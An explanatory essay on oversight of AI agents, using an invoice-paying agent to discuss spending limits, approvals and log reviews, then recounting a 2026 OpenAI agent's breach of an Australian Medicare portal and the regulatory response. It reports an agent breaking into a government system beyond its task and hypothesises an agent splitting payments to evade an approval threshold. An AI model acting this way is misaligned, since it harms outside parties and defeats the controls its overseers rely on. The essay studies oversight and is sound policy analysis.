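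| Control | Who sets it | Who provides the means | Who carries it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending limit: small payments come from a separate account, topped up to 35,000 euros each morning | Finance director | The bank | The bank, by refusing payments once the account is empty |
| Approval threshold: payments of 1,000 euros or more wait for a person | Finance director | Product builder | An accounts clerk |
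| Daily review: 20 random small payments | Finance director | Product builder (logs) and the bank (statements) | A second clerk |

The threshold gives the clerk time to check the large invoices properly. At six minutes an invoice, the ten large ones take an hour a day, whereas checking all 100 would take ten hours.

The limit and the review together cap the loss from small payments. If the agent starts paying the wrong people in the morning and the second clerk notices that evening, the company loses at most 35,000 euros. If the company reviewed payments only once a week, it could lose

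5 × 35,000 = 175,000 euros.

The limit doesn't depend on the model behaving well, because the agent cannot change what the bank allows.

The review is weaker than it looks. Ordinary small invoices come to 27,000 euros a day, which leaves room for a fraudster to send eight fake ones of 990 euros each. A random sample of 20 from the resulting 98 small payments would include at least one of the fakes about 85 percent of the time. With a single fake invoice among 91, the chance falls to

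20 ÷ 91 ≈ 22 percent.

After losing money this way, the finance director could add an escalation condition that holds any payment to a new or changed bank account for approval, whatever the amount. The furniture maker should write that rule, since it can call its timber supplier to check whether the account has changed. But the product builder has to make such a rule possible, and its approval prompt has to show the clerk that the account is new.

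*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* distinguishes four kinds of failure, which point to different parties. For the invoice agent they might look like this:

| Failure | Example | Who could most easily have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | No rule covers changed bank accounts | Furniture maker |
| Translation | The director sets a limit per supplier, but the product applies it per invoice | Product builder |
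| Compliance | The agent splits a bill for 3,000 euros into four payments to stay under the threshold | Model builder and product builder |
| Inspection | The second clerk marks the log as read without opening it | Furniture maker |

The paper holds the principal morally answerable regardless of fault, because the principal had an earlier chance to take precautions. That makes sense if being answerable means the furniture maker owes an unpaid supplier an explanation. But it would be a bad rule for dividing the loss, because a product builder whose software misapplied the limit would have less reason to fix it.

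Written limits on an agent can also create an illusion of control, a risk the paper discusses. A director who has set twenty careful rules may feel safe even if nobody reads the logs.

### What the model builder keeps

Wang separates two decisions that people often treat as one. In Wang's view, the model builder should have strong authority over whether to release a model and whether to give it access to dangerous tools, because the builder sees new capabilities first. The organisation that authorises a particular action and bears its consequences should decide whether that action goes ahead.

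In the invoice agent example, the model builder sees a transfer of 4,000 euros as one request among millions, and nothing in the request shows whether the timber arrived. The builder could block the payment, but it would have what Wang calls "authority without consequence". The same problem arises when an agent changes a setting on a live system or gives a contractor temporary access during an emergency. Whether either action is acceptable depends on local facts, such as who may approve an exception and how easily the company could reverse the change.

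Companies differ greatly in competence, so one strict rule from the model builder might be safer than thousands of local ones. Wang accepts that a model builder can set minimum protections, with standard safeguards and refusals, but argues that a uniform rule can't be used to determine whether one bank's transfer meets that bank's own obligations. This seems right for ordinary payments. Minimum protections matter more for small deployers, which may have nobody able to write good limits, so the product builder should supply cautious defaults.

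The argument for giving the deployer final authority is weaker where the deployer doesn't bear the consequences. The furniture maker loses its own money if its agent pays a fraudster. But when a bank wrongly refuses a loan, most of the harm falls on the applicant, and the Dutch tax authority's false accusations mainly hurt the families it accused. In such cases, it is safe to give the deployer final authority only if someone outside sets a minimum standard of oversight and checks that the deployer meets it.

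Wang also wants each action to have a record that the deployer can keep when it changes suppliers. For a payment, the record would show which rule applied, who approved it, what happened, and whether the system waited for the approval. That last detail matters because some products only notify a person while the action is under way. A clerk who is notified this way cannot stop the payment, whatever the company's policy says.

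According to an IBM survey that Wang cites, two thirds of chief information and technology officers are accountable for AI systems they don't fully control. The survey supports giving deployers more authority, but that authority would not help them much unless builders also put separate permissions and usable logs into the product.

Singapore's 2026 Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, a practical guide for companies that deploy agents, puts most of the responsibility on the deployer. As Wang describes it, the framework asks the following:

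- The deployer keeps humans accountable, builds meaningful human control into the agent's whole lifecycle, and adopts technical controls and procedures.
- The deployer also allocates responsibilities clearly, both among its own staff and with outside parties, which would include the builders.
- Users take some responsibility for how they use the agent.

The furniture maker would therefore name the clerk who approves payments, agree with the product builder on who keeps the approval step working, and teach its staff what the agent can't do. The agreement may be the hardest part, because a small customer usually has to accept a large software company's standard contract.

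### What disclosure leaves out

Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that the EU's AI Act can handle agents. They think its rules rest on three assumptions: that people can say what a system is when it is deployed, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that each party has a clear role. All three are harder to rely on when an agent plans its own steps and picks up new tools.

Most agents count as AI systems under the Act, but many are not high-risk. The Act does not list paying a furniture maker's bills as a high-risk use, so its human oversight duties would probably not apply to the invoice agent. If the company told the same agent to rank job applicants, those duties could apply, as they could to the retailer that used a chatbot for this.

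The Act also relies heavily on builders to tell the next company in the chain what it needs to know. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents widen the gaps in knowledge between these companies, and that disclosure by builders doesn't solve the problem of responsibility being spread across many parties. With the invoice agent, the model builder may know that the model sometimes trusts a forged document, the product builder knows which payment tools the agent can use, and the furniture maker knows that it pays small invoices without approval. Each could tell the next company what it knows, and the fraud would still succeed if nobody put the three facts together. The supplier whose bill goes unpaid would receive none of these disclosures.

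Regulators are no better placed to oversee an agent, because they inspect occasionally while it acts all the time. Gardhouse and colleagues add that the EU AI Act splits enforcement between national authorities and the EU's AI Office, and that this split could delay a response.

Their criticism is persuasive about disclosure but weaker against limits that require little knowledge of the model. The separate bank account protects the furniture maker even if the model builder discloses nothing. Such limits are easy to set for money but harder for an agent that writes letters or gives advice, because the harm comes from the content. For those uses, the deployer depends much more on what the builders disclose.

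### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into a data portal of Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) says this happened during the company's own training and evaluation, so OpenAI was both builder and deployer, as Uber was in Tempe. Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reports that the model was for internal use only and lacked the safeguards of the company's public products.

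Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from almost 100 pages of messages released in parliament. The agent's task was to research medical spending. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Then it broke into the Medicare statistics portal and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records or other personal information.

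The table combines that account with Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). Dates are in Australian time.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaches the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident after reviewing old agent runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox meant for security tips from the public |
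| 11 September | Services Australia's staff find the email in their daily check |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness and tell the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber security agency |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office has now been told, nine days after the email |
| 22 September | Services Australia first contacts OpenAI for details |

OpenAI found the breach itself, but only because a July incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, had prompted it to review billions of earlier runs. The government heard about the breach 83 days after it happened. OpenAI took up to 54 days to record the breach, and at least 29 more passed before the government heard. OpenAI says it wanted to finish its investigation before giving details, but concedes that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

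Anticipatory oversight would have suited this case well. As the principal, OpenAI could have limited which outside systems the agent could reach and made a failed attempt to get non-public data an escalation condition. The agent's failure at the Institute of Health and Welfare would then have stopped the run before the agent turned to Medicare. The review of old runs was a form of inspection, but it came too late to protect the portal. With billions of runs, people can read only those that software selects, so the software has to make its selection soon after each run.

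Wang's division of authority is harder to apply to the breach, because OpenAI had authority over both the model and the action, while an Australian agency that had not consented bore the consequences. A careful decision about releasing the model would not have helped either, since OpenAI had not released it. When a company runs an agent that can reach other people's systems, a regulator needs to protect outsiders, even if the company calls the run training.

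Gardhouse and colleagues are right that disclosure can fail to reach those who need it. Here it failed because the one company that had all the information about the run sent it late, to an inbox that staff checked once a day, and not because responsibility was scattered.

### What Australia proposed

The Australian government commissioned a review from its own agencies. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found both the timing and the method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It also faulted the government's procedures, which worked for malicious attacks but not for a new kind of incident with no attacker. It recommended that the government consider requiring AI safety incidents to be reported within a fixed time.

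On 10 November the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations and announced plans for an AI safety regulator. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the regulator could impose significant penalties on companies that break mandatory safety rules, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report cyber incidents quickly. The existing AI Safety Institute would carry out the checks.

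The rules would apply to every company that wants to operate in Australia with the most advanced models, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach of a government portal* (2026). They would require security controls at every stage of development and deployment, so they would cover an internal model like the one that entered the portal, whereas checks on finished products alone would have missed it.

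The review also suggested a "failure to prevent" offence. A company responsible for developing a model could be guilty if the model engaged in harmful conduct and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. This could help in cases like OpenAI's, where it is unclear whether the breach broke any existing Australian law, and it would put the blame on the company instead of the employee who started the run. Courts would have to decide which steps are reasonable. The model builder should not automatically be guilty when a furniture maker sets a careless spending limit.

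The government left the details for legislation planned for 2027. If the reporting deadline runs from the day a company discovers an incident, a company that never examines its agents' runs never has to report anything. Even a deadline of one day after discovery would have shortened the delay over Medicare by only about a month. To shorten it further, the law would also have to require developers to check each agent run within days.
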